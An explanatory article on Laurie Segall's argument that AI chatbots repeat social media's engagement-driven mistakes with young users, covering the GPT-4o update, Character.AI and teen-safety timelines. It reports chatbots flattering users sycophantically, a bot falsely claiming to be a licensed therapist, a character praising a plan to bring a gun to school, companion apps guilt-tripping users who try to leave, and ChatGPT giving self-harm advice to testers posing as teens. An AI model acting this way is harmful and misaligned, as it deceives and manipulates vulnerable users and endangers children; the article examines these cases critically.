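# Laurie Segall's argument that AI chatbots repeat social media's mistakes with young users

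## Who Laurie Segall is and where the comparison was made

Laurie Segall is an American technology journalist. She covered Facebook and other young companies for CNN in the 2010s and now runs her own company, Mostly Human Media. Since 2024 she has reported repeatedly on chatbots and children, and she argues that AI companies are following the course that social media companies took.

The argument consists of three claims: AI companies release products quickly, before anyone knows much about their effects; they design those products to hold people's attention; and they protect teenagers only after harm has become public. This three-part version is a reconstruction, because Segall made the comparison in pieces over several years, often in conversation with guests who hold a stronger version of it than she does.

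Segall's reporting covers two kinds of chatbot. Companion chatbots are used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, and are often built for that purpose. The public broadcaster KQED distinguishes them from general-use tools, which can do things like write a cover letter. The companion service Segall has covered most closely is Character.AI, where users talk with invented or borrowed characters. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are made for many tasks, though some people, including Segall, also confide in them. In Mostly Human's *AI Wants to Be Your Friend. That’s the Problem* (2026), she said that she had talked to ChatGPT about business and a relative's illness, and that her husband jokes about it being "the third in our relationship".

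### Reporting on Facebook

Segall began covering technology at CNN in 2009 and became the network's senior technology correspondent. Her most prominent CNN interview was with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, at the company's headquarters in March 2018. It followed the news that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained Facebook users' data collected through a personality quiz. About 300,000 people took the quiz, but Facebook's rules at the time also let its maker collect data about their friends, so as many as 87 million people were affected. Zuckerberg had said nothing in public for several days. He told Segall that it was "a major breach of trust" and apologised. When she asked whether he would testify before Congress, he said he would if it was the right thing to do. Senator John Thune later told her that this answer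 was one reason lawmakers pressed harder for him to appear.

That interview became part of CNN's *Facebook at 15*, a 90-minute documentary that Segall presented in February 2019. She had spent months going in and out of the company's campus, and she stated her conclusions most clearly in a first-person essay written to accompany the film and carried by the television station WGNO. She wrote that Facebook had always had "a tremendous blindspot" in that it connected billions of people yet "lacked a basic understanding of human beings". She attributed this to hubris. The confidence that let Zuckerberg launch products over his users' protests had made the company what it was, but it had also left the company unprepared for their effects. Executives kept telling her that they had concentrated on the good and failed to foresee the bad.

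Segall criticised Facebook but still thought it could change. On the day of the broadcast, she told a CNN (2019) media programme that the company was taking misinformation "very seriously", though it would have to "burst their own filter bubble" and listen to outsiders. She said that for as long as she had covered technology, Facebook had described itself as "just the pipes", with no responsibility for what flowed through them, and that this position had now collapsed. The film ends with the question of whether what is good for Facebook's business is good for society, which Segall does not answer.

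The documentary covers privacy, Russian interference in the 2016 election, hate speech and the violence in Myanmar, but not how Facebook affects minors. Segall's Facebook reporting is therefore good evidence of what she thought about how a fast-growing technology company behaves, but much weaker support for a comparison about young users, which she came to later and through a different story.

Segall left CNN in 2019 and co-founded a studio called Dot Dot Dot, which became Mostly Human Media in 2023. Her memoir of the technology boom, *Special Characters*, came out in March 2022.

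### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, then discovered that he had fallen in love with a chatbot on Character.AI, and she sued the company. According to Machines Like Us' *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son’s Death?* (2025), a podcast episode with Garcia and her lawyer, the family alleges that Setzer developed a "harmful dependency" on the chatbot and that this and a lack of safeguards led to his death. The suit also names Google, on the grounds that Character.AI's founders developed the underlying technology while they worked there. Greenfield's *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old’s suicide, mom’s lawsuit alleges* (2024) also presents the causal claim as the mother's allegation.

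Segall had been following the case for months before it became public. Her full interview with Garcia, recorded for her new show *Dear Tomorrow*, appeared on 24 October 2024 as part of Center for Humane Technology's *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024). The centre is a nonprofit that campaigns against addictive technology. Its co-founder Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, had already criticised Facebook's business model in Segall's documentary about the company.

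Segall has since said that she read the boy's conversations with the chatbot. She described it as highly sexualised and manipulative, and said that it did not direct him to a person when he talked about ending his life. She was about five months pregnant when she interviewed Garcia, and she says the subject became personal for her with this case.

In the Harris episode of Mostly Human, Segall recalled that the centre had introduced her to Garcia, and Harris said that his staff had served as expert advisers in several lawsuits over suicides, including Garcia's. The organisation that did most to develop the comparison with social media therefore also brought Segall her central case, and it was advising one side in court. Segall formed her own reading of the chat logs, but she did not come to the case and the theory separately, so her agreement with Harris should not count as two independent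 observers reaching the same view.

### The occasions, in order

The earliest occasion came well before ChatGPT, when Segall interviewed Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, for her podcast *First Contact*. The blurb for the *Sam Altman* episode is undated, but according to it, they first met ten years earlier, when he had a location-sharing app called Loopt. Segall started on the technology beat in 2009 and launched her studio at the end of 2019, so the episode probably dates from around 2020. In the producers' paraphrase, Altman thought that the previous decade of technology had been a warm-up, that Silicon Valley "didn't exactly get it right", and that the stakes were now higher. This is close to the premise of Segall's later argument, but it was Altman's view, from a conversation about disruption in general. The blurb doesn't mention chatbots for children.

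The comparison took its present form in October 2024, when the Center for Humane Technology published the Garcia interview along with a conversation between Segall and Aza Raskin, Harris's co-founder. In its introduction, the centre says that social media began a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" and that generative AI will supercharge it by exploiting people's need for intimacy. These are the centre's words, not Segall's, although she took part in the conversation.

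Similar caution applies to Scrolling2Death's *A New Era of Addictive Intelligence (with Laurie Segall)*, an autumn 2024 interview for a podcast about children's online safety. According to the host's summary, Segall discussed the risks of social media alongside those of "empathetic" AI companions, stressed how little regulation there was, and called on lawmakers to act urgently. It is unclear from the summary whether she said that AI companies were repeating particular mistakes or only that both products are dangerous for children.

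Segall's podcast *Mostly Human* started in late March 2026, and its first subject was children. In the episode *Parenting at the Speed of AI, with Dr. Becky*, she and the clinical psychologist Becky Kennedy discussed what happens to children who grow up with instant answers and constant validation. The producers' description mentions AI companions but not social media.

Segall interviewed Altman again a week later, this time at his home. iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), the press release for the episode, quotes him as saying he would rather be "on the late end of what's reasonable" in letting his son talk to AI. He also told Segall that building the video app Sora into ChatGPT would have created incentives OpenAI did not want.

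Segall gave her side of the conversation in Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman’s Revealing New Interview*. She had told Altman that he was raising her child too, whether he realised it or not. The two had argued over whether AI companies' incentives are compatible with a healthier society, and she had challenged OpenAI's wish to limit state legislation. She said that 15 years of covering both founders and the people their products affect had led her to believe that Silicon Valley's ideals do not always survive contact with reality. She was applying a judgement drawn from the social media years to an AI company, though her account did not mention social media by name.

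Segall made the comparison explicitly on 7 May 2026, in the episode of Mostly Human with Harris. In her introduction, she summarized his criticism that social media platforms exploit psychological weaknesses, isolate people and make them dependent on scrolling. Then, speaking for herself, she added, "it's a model that AI is now following." The introduction also includes the phrase that usually accompanies the comparison, that social media hacked attention and AI is hacking attachment, but she uses it to describe Harris's concern.

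Later in the episode she offered a comparison that does seem to be hers, since she presented it to Harris as her own worry and asked what he thought. Social media shut people inside filter bubbles, where an algorithm chose which views they saw. With chatbots, she said, "we're only going to see versions of ourself." Her concern is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. She gave an example from trying out Character.AI, where she told a "school bully" character that she was thinking of bringing a gun to school. The character discouraged her at first, but about four messages later it was calling her brave. This was one informal test, recalled from memory, so it shows that a conversation could go this way but not how often that happened.

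In the same conversation, Segall also said she expected extraordinary benefits from AI and saw a case for chatbots that help people who cannot afford a therapist. Weeks earlier, she had devoted an episode to the chief executive of a company that makes a mental-health chatbot. The Mostly Human episode after the one with Harris covered MIT Media Lab research on people in relationships with AI, many of whom had never meant to start one.

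### Who made which claim

Segall herself made the claim about fast release in the case of Facebook. Her CNN documentary covers Facemash, a site Zuckerberg built before Facebook where Harvard students rated each other's looks. His sister Randi says in the film that his instinct was always to release things first and perfect them later. Segall, who narrates, calls this "creating and breaking in the name of connecting" and says the theme grew as the stakes did.

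In the film, the journalist Nicholas Carlson recalls that a sign reading "move fast and break things" used to hang in Facebook's lobby. UC Davis' article *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted*, which draws the same parallel between chatbots and social media without mentioning Segall, describes the phrase as Zuckerberg's early motto. Segall does not use it in the documentary or the Harris episode, and there is no known quotation in which she applies it to AI companies. Almost all the talk of a reckless AI race comes from Harris, who told her that the companies are racing for market dominance and that accelerating without steering can only end in a crash.

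The claim Segall has made most directly about both social media and AI is that they are designed for engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. In 2019 she told viewers, "The longer people stay on their Facebook feeds the more money Facebook makes." In 2026 she said that AI was following that model. The explanation of why an AI company would want a dependent user comes from Harris, not Segall. When she raised the incentives behind chatbots with him, she introduced them as something he talks about, and she did the same with the typing dots that make a chatbot seem human.

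The Facebook half of the comparison about late protection again comes from Segall herself. In the documentary, she says that Facebook took a month to react to the outcry over Beacon, a 2007 advertising product that told people's friends what they had bought, and describes months of "inaction and denials" over Russian interference. She also reports that the company was warned about anti-Muslim hatred in Myanmar from 2013, and that critics thought it moved too slowly.

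Segall's remarks about AI are mostly about governments. On Scrolling 2 Death, she complained about the lack of regulation. She told Katie Couric Media that victims of sexually explicit deepfakes had only state laws to turn to, because federal law tends to lag. Neither remark is about when a chatbot company introduced protections for its teenage users. The claim that AI companies waited for public harm before they acted is an inference from the Setzer family's allegation that safeguards were lacking and from the order in which events became public. It is the easiest of the three claims to check, since product launches and safety features have dates.

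## The incentive to keep users engaged, in feeds and in chatbots

Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have far more posts available than any one person could look at, so software has to choose among them. It does this by prediction. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The company gives each reaction a weight and adds up the results. In simplified form:

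score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + w₄ × expected viewing time

Here P is the predicted probability of a reaction and each w is the weight the company has chosen for it. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, with advertisements between them, so users see more advertisements when they stay longer. What they do next becomes data for later predictions. Real systems use many more signals, including some that push spam down. But if upsetting posts draw comments, and comments carry a high weight, those posts will rise even if nobody decided they should.

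The commercial incentive is largely undisputed. According to Fortune (2025), investors expect Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to make better products that increase engagement and so sell more ads. The dispute is over what this does to children. At the trial of New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta, Linda Singer, a lawyer arguing the state's case, said that "the output is meant to be engagement and time spent for kids" and called this a choice Meta had made, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Meta has not agreed that social media addiction exists, according to CBS News, though its executives acknowledged "problematic use" at the trial.

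### How companies tune a chatbot

A chatbot writes each reply afresh rather than ranking existing posts, so much of the tuning happens earlier, in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on good example answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

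User approval is the signal most like the predictions behind a feed, because in both cases the company learns from people's immediate reactions what to give them more of. But approval doesn't always mean more engagement, since a person may be delighted with a two-line answer and close the app.

Other features, such as a persona, do more to bring people back. Harris told Mostly Human that Character.AI's insight was that a child who loves Star Wars would rather talk to Princess Leia than type questions next to a blinking cursor. Early usage suggests that many people wanted this. *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion* (Metz, 2023) reports that by July 2023 users had sent 36 million messages to a version of the video game character Mario and nearly 133 million to a character from the game Genshin Impact. The site was getting close to 200 million visits a month, and its users skewed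 young.

Memory can also keep users engaged. A chatbot that remembers a user's sick relative can ask about her the next day, which makes it more useful but also harder to leave for a competitor without that information. Meta has an advantage because it already holds so much information about people. Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025) reported that Meta's chatbot could use information the company already had about a user, and that Meta could train its models on the conversations. Users in the United States could tell the chatbot not to remember particular details but had no broader way to opt out.

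Harris also describes anthropomorphic design, meaning features that make software seem human. His examples include typing dots that appear, vanish and return, as if someone had deleted a message and started again, and a chatbot that says it has just come back from dinner. He treats all of this as deliberate. The dots must be, since somebody had to program them. The dinner remark is less clearly deliberate, because a model trained on human conversation will produce such remarks unless somebody trains it not to.

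### The GPT-4o update

The clearest example of how user approval can affect a chatbot is OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes, each of which had looked good on its own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In the company's early assessment, the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory feature made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

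Training on thumbs-up ratings could teach a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose someone describes a plan to quit a job without any savings, and the model can either raise doubts or call the plan brave. If people tend to approve of the second reply, training will make such replies more common, whether or not the plan is any good. Users rate an answer by how it feels when they read it, and they may not learn for months whether it was good advice.

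Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and launched the update because the users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The problem was obvious by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

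This is strong evidence for part of Segall's argument, since it comes from the company itself. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers from users than to the doubts of people who had spent time with the product. It also admitted that it had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus, much as Facebook's executives had told Segall that they failed to foresee the bad. But the episode doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to keep people talking. The new signal measured approval, and although OpenAI looked at "usage patterns" in its user trials, its account does not list time spent as a training target. The company also withdrew the update within days.

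Users' attachment to the model mattered commercially anyway. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August and cut off access to GPT-4o and other older models, Platformer reported, it set off the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI restored access to the older models within about a week. It also raised usage limits, so some of the complaints were evidently about those rather than a lost companion. Still, the company had learned that taking away a familiar chatbot could hurt its business.

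### From attention to attachment

Harris's explanation is that human attention is limited, so social media companies competed for it by exploiting people's fear of missing out and their wish for approval. With companion chatbots, he argues, companies compete instead for attachment, the bond people have with the person they want to call after a bad day. He thinks companies are competing for "that dominant slot in your life".

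Harris adds a motive unrelated to advertising, which is that companies need conversations as training data to build more powerful models. He says Google considered fictional characters for children too risky for its brand, so it spun Character.AI out and stood to get the data back. He offers no document for this in the episode, and Metz gives a different account of the company's origins, in which two Google researchers decided to start their own company in 2021 and raised $150 million from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Harris's general point about data is plausible, and Meta's terms allow that use, but his claim about Google needs more support than he gives it.

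Segall added that feeds surround people with like-minded views, while chatbots show them "versions of ourself". Harris replied that people normally test their beliefs against other people, who may squint or raise an eyebrow. Segall's term for what users lose is friction. In iHeart's *My AI Boyfriend*, her episode on relationships with chatbots, she said that people scroll social media for a dopamine hit but that with AI "we scroll for intimacy", and that friction "is what makes us human". She told Katie Couric Media that she had also discussed friction at length with Altman and asked whether AI gives children too many shortcuts.

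Her contrast fits the way the two products work. Even a very narrow feed shows things other people made, whereas a chatbot writes its reply for one reader, based on what that reader has just typed. But Segall goes too far in saying "only" versions of ourselves. Chatbots do contradict people, and OpenAI's written rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. The GPT-4o update failed by the company's own standard, and Segall describes where chatbots end up when that kind of failure goes uncorrected.

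### Segall's tests on Character.AI

Segall and her team tried Character.AI while she was reporting on the Setzer case. A "psychologist" character told them it was a real, licensed therapist. It kept insisting after they said they knew it wasn't, even though a small disclaimer at the bottom of the screen said everything was made up. Segall wondered how a 14- or 15-year-old would react.

The character she describes closely resembles Psychologist, a bot that was already popular. Metz found that it had received 30 million messages by early July 2023. Its opening line was "Hello, I'm a Psychologist. What brings you here today?" Stephen Ilardi, a clinical psychologist at the University of Kansas, found this worrying because a psychologist is by definition a trained professional. Pennsylvania is now suing over the same kind of impersonation.

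One test of the psychologist character is quite useful evidence. A chatbot cannot hold a licence, so any claim to have one is false, and the test shows that the disclaimer did not prevent the claim. But chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a different answer next time. Users also write the characters on Character.AI, so one may behave quite differently from another.

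When Segall said she planned to bring a gun to school, a "school bully" character eventually praised the plan. The reply was dangerous, but the reason for it is harder to interpret. Segall said these systems "go in the direction that you want to go in". She may be right, but a character written as a bully might also encourage violence because it suits the part. To test these explanations, someone would have to repeat the threat many times with different characters and include some conversations in which the user clearly hopes to be talked out of it.

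### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues measured one engagement tactic more systematically by examining how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. This is a good moment to study because the user has just said they intend to stop, so the app's next message can only let them leave or make leaving harder.

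On average, 37.4% of the apps' replies contained at least one form of emotional manipulation. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some were written as if the chatbot could physically stop the user from leaving. The most common kinds suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer from neglect. These replies came after an exchange of only four messages.

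The average leaves out Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, which produced no manipulative replies. The researchers took this as support for their assumption that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. It does show that a companion app can say goodbye normally, but one app is weak evidence about the cause. The percentages alone also cannot show whether the other companies trained their chatbots to manipulate users or whether the chatbots picked it up from clingy characters in fiction and the companies never trained it out. The effect on the user may be much the same either way, but the difference matters for Segall's claim about design, because accusing a company of intending this behaviour is different from accusing it of failing to prevent it.

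### Two claims from the Harris episode

Harris told Segall that Noam Shazeer, Character.AI's co-founder and then its chief executive, had written in a slide deck for investors that the company was trying to replace "your mom", not Google. Shazeer also used the line in an interview with Metz in spring 2023, but he introduced it as something he joked about and quickly added, "We don't want to replace anybody's mom."

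"I joke" suggests that Shazeer had used the line before, so investors may have heard it too. But Harris gave no source for the slide deck. The setting matters because the line would be close to a statement of strategy in a pitch, while in Metz's interview it shows only that Shazeer knew how intimate his product could become and found this funny.

Harris's other claim, which is far more serious, was that Mark Zuckerberg had "instructed his team" to build companions that would have sensual conversations with eight-year-olds. He added that Zuckerberg had not actively wanted this. In Harris's account, Zuckerberg believed he had lost to TikTok by being too careful with Instagram, and he had safeguards removed because they were holding back growth.

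Part of this comes from an August 2025 Reuters investigation, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and one example of an acceptable reply had a bot admiring the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. They did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the permissive passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The report does not mention an order from Zuckerberg.

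There is evidence that Zuckerberg wanted looser rules in general. A Reuters article, reposted in *Today's Articles (19/8/2025)* (kermit, 2025), cites two people who said that he had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Internal messages that New Mexico filed in court in January 2026 also suggest that he wanted fewer restrictions. According to *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (Aaj News, 2026), a republished Reuters story, a summary of a February 2024 meeting recorded that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". That March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but generative AI managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

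But according to a message in the same filing, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. He wrote none of the cited documents, and Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The records support the claim that he pressed for fewer restrictions on companions, and they contain secondhand evidence that he turned down parental controls. They don't support the claim that he ordered sensual chats with eight-year-olds. The link to TikTok is Harris's interpretation of Zuckerberg's motives.

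In an email included in the filing, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become the main thing teenagers used the companions for. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

### Who pays for the conversation

The comparison between chatbots and feeds is strongest for Meta, which sells advertising around both. In October 2025 Fortune reported that the company had tied people's private AI chats to its ad business. A longer conversation can therefore help Meta by keeping someone in its apps and by revealing what they might buy.

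Subscriptions work differently because a customer on a flat monthly plan pays the same after ten messages or ten thousand, while every reply adds to the company's computing bill. The most profitable subscriber pays every month and hardly uses the product. But people tend to cancel things they don't use, so the company still needs them to care about it. In 2023, when Character.AI's servers were often overloaded, its first paid plan let users skip the queue and get faster replies for $10 a month, as Metz reported. Shazeer said that paying users subsidised the rest. The people most likely to pay to avoid a wait are those who badly want to get back to a conversation, so a subscription can reward the company for users' attachment even though it doesn't reward it for each extra hour of use.

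OpenAI built ChatGPT's business mainly on subscriptions and began testing advertisements in early 2026. Altman had been reluctant about ads, a subject that came up in BG2Pod's interview with Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product. Advertising gives the company a new reason to want free users to stay, though an ad beside a question about running shoes can earn money without a long visit, as search ads do. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", quoted in The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026). Outsiders would need to see the company's internal targets to check this.

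### The closure of Sora

OpenAI's Sora app resembled social media, with a feed of AI-generated videos. Harris cited it and Meta's similar Vibes as proof that companies promising to cure cancer were in fact building products to keep people scrolling. While OpenAI was developing Sora, Altman made himself use TikTok to learn from it. According to The Next Web, his use grew from ten minutes before bed to three hours on a Saturday afternoon. He said he had enjoyed it "like a drug", and he deleted TikTok.

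OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora after roughly six months. The Next Web's headline attributes the decision to the same addictiveness that made Altman delete TikTok, but its article, like nearly every other source, cites computing power. OpenAI's statement to Engadget, in *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), referred to focus and growing demand for computing. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that the videos cost $15 million a day, and an executive who called this "completely unsustainable". The company was also under pressure from its rival Anthropic and wanted to concentrate on coding, which was more lucrative. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, wrote that Sora seemed to use massive computing power without earning enough to justify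 it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said more broadly in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that it is hard to sustain two separate lines of models when computing is scarce.

Altman gave Segall both explanations. "It's all about compute," he said in the interview that iHeartMedia publicised. The unwanted incentives came with the earlier plan to build Sora into ChatGPT. He said that to win with that plan, OpenAI would have had to make choices that it "just didn't want to make".

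With that remark, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, conceded Segall's basic point that building a product around a feed pushes a company towards choices it would rather not make. The remark was about the plan, not the closure, so it doesn't show that OpenAI gave up a profitable app on principle. Sora cost $15 million a day and was losing money. Computing costs offer little protection to young people who confide in companion chatbots, because text is far cheaper to generate than video.

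## How long protections for teenagers took to follow the product

Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and introduced accounts for teenagers in 2024. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and released a version for teenagers in August 2026. In *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) compared these dates for the Associated Press and found that AI companies were moving "somewhat more quickly" than social media companies had.

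The gap is longer than those dates suggest, because Instagram opened to the public in October 2010, before Meta (then called Facebook) bought it. The comparison also leaves out Character.AI. The table below measures the gap from the public launch of each of the three products.

| | Instagram | Character.AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public launch | October 2010 | September 2022 | November 2022 |
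| First widely reported harm to a teenager | January 2019 | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| First parental controls | March 2022 | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| First teen product or ban | September 2024 | November 2025 | August 2026 |
| Launch to reported harm | 8 years 3 months | 2 years 1 month | 2 years 9 months |
| Reported harm to parental controls | 3 years 2 months | 5 months | 1 month |
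| Launch to parental controls | 11 years 5 months | 2 years 6 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Launch to teen product or ban | 13 years 11 months | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 9 months |

The dates of harm involve the most judgement. For Instagram, the date is the month when the father of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died in 2017, told the BBC that the app had helped to kill her. Complaints about bullying on Instagram are older, and an earlier date would make the company look even slower. For each of the two chatbots, it is the date of the first lawsuit over a teenager's death. All three dates mark when an allegation became widely known, whether or not anyone has proved it.

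Segall's claim that protection came late holds up. It came sooner with chatbots than with Instagram, but in all three cases parental controls and teen versions arrived only after a reported death. ChatGPT ran for 33 months without parental controls, and OpenAI then added them within five weeks of a lawsuit. That is a short time to build such a feature from nothing, so OpenAI had probably begun work earlier. Most of the difference in delay between Instagram and the chatbots comes from how long each product ran before a death made the news.

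The size of the difference depends on what counts as protection. Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm within weeks of the Russell interview, which is as fast as anything OpenAI did. In 2021 it stopped adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them and made new accounts for under-16s private by default. If those changes count, Instagram's delay falls to between ten and eleven years. OpenAI, too, began estimating users' ages and restricting the accounts of suspected minors in January 2026, before its teen product came out. Both chatbots also had some general safeguards from early on, such as refusals and content filters, but the table excludes them because they were not specific to teenagers.

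The number of years is also a crude measure of exposure. Instagram had roughly 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users before it had any parental controls. Huamani and Ortutay cite a Pew Research Center finding that 64% of American teenagers have used chatbots. When a product spreads this quickly, a three-year delay may leave as many children unprotected as a much longer delay did in Instagram's early days.

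The dates show that all three companies let 13-year-olds use essentially the adult product, though OpenAI's terms asked for a parent's permission. They are weaker evidence of whether the companies released their products too quickly, since a late safety feature does not reveal how much testing came before launch. More direct evidence would have to come from inside the companies. The lawsuit against OpenAI discussed below alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies liability, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

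### Character.AI and the Garcia lawsuit

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024, eight months after her son's death. The company announced changes the same day, including a notice after an hour of use and new limits on what its characters could say to minors. In December, days after two Texas families also sued, it introduced a separate model for users under 18. In March 2025 it added a parental tool, a weekly email showing how long a teenager had spent on the service and which characters they talked to most. The tool did not let parents read the conversations or block anything.

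Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, and she allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product, as long as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. Google also remained a defendant, although it said it had not designed or managed the app.

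On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It limited them to two hours a day, then closed the feature to them on 25 November, 13 months after Garcia sued. The company said recent news reports and questions from regulators had influenced the decision. Two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement.

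Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), a Character.AI spokesperson called the agreement "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" by families over alleged injuries to minors. The spokesperson said the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety and would push competitors to do the same. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, and Conway's ruling remains a preliminary one by a single trial judge.

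Meetali Jain, Garcia's lawyer, told the Bureau that chatbots harm people "in a much shorter period of time" than social media does. She estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation about harm they attribute to chatbots. They came to her because they believed they had a case, so the number doesn't measure how common such harm is. But if she is right about the speed, chatbot companies need to respond faster than Instagram did just to protect children equally well.

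Pennsylvania has taken a different route. On 1 May 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026), in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, asked a court to stop Character.AI from practising medicine without a licence. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, it can seek an injunction without showing that the conduct injured any particular person, so it can act before a death. The case concerns users of all ages, and the law covers only chatbots that act as doctors.

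### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its November reply to the lawsuit, the company denied responsibility, argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT and violated its terms, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

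A warning had come earlier that August, when researchers at a watchdog group posed as 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to write suicide letters to their parents and explain how to hide an eating disorder (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). The chatbot usually cautioned them against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed advice.

OpenAI's parental controls, launched on 29 September, let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and switch off features such as memory. OpenAI could also alert parents if it detected signs of acute distress. These controls only helped families who set them up. ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, needs no action from parents. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically moves people into it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its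 software estimates that they are under 18. Ortutay reported that ChatGPT for Teens has tighter restrictions on suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual conversations, and that OpenAI prevents the chatbot from suggesting that it has feelings. The last rule addresses one of the human-like features that Harris and Segall had criticised.

Lawsuits against OpenAI continued after the new version. Eight states sued the company on 14 October, alleging that it had built ChatGPT to win users' trust and then harmed them, including by coaching teenagers to hurt themselves. Florida had sued in June, and there were also dozens of private lawsuits, according to the Platformer report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), Jain's organisation, announced three more in the week the eight states sued, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

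OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) pointed out that all the states' allegations may concern events before the teen version came out. The states answer that the current version may be no safer. A week earlier, Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, had found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended, and it urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they did. The launch date in the table is therefore when OpenAI offered a protected product, which may not be when teenagers were actually protected.

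### Meta's settlement with the states

More than 40 state attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, 13 years after Instagram launched. They alleged that its design encouraged compulsive use by children and that the company had misled the public about the risks. Florida sued OpenAI about three and a half years after ChatGPT launched, so state governments moved faster with chatbots too.

The trial against Meta opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The company settled eight days later, the day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Weeks earlier, a New Mexico judge had ordered it to pay $567 million in a separate case. Meta said it would appeal that order.

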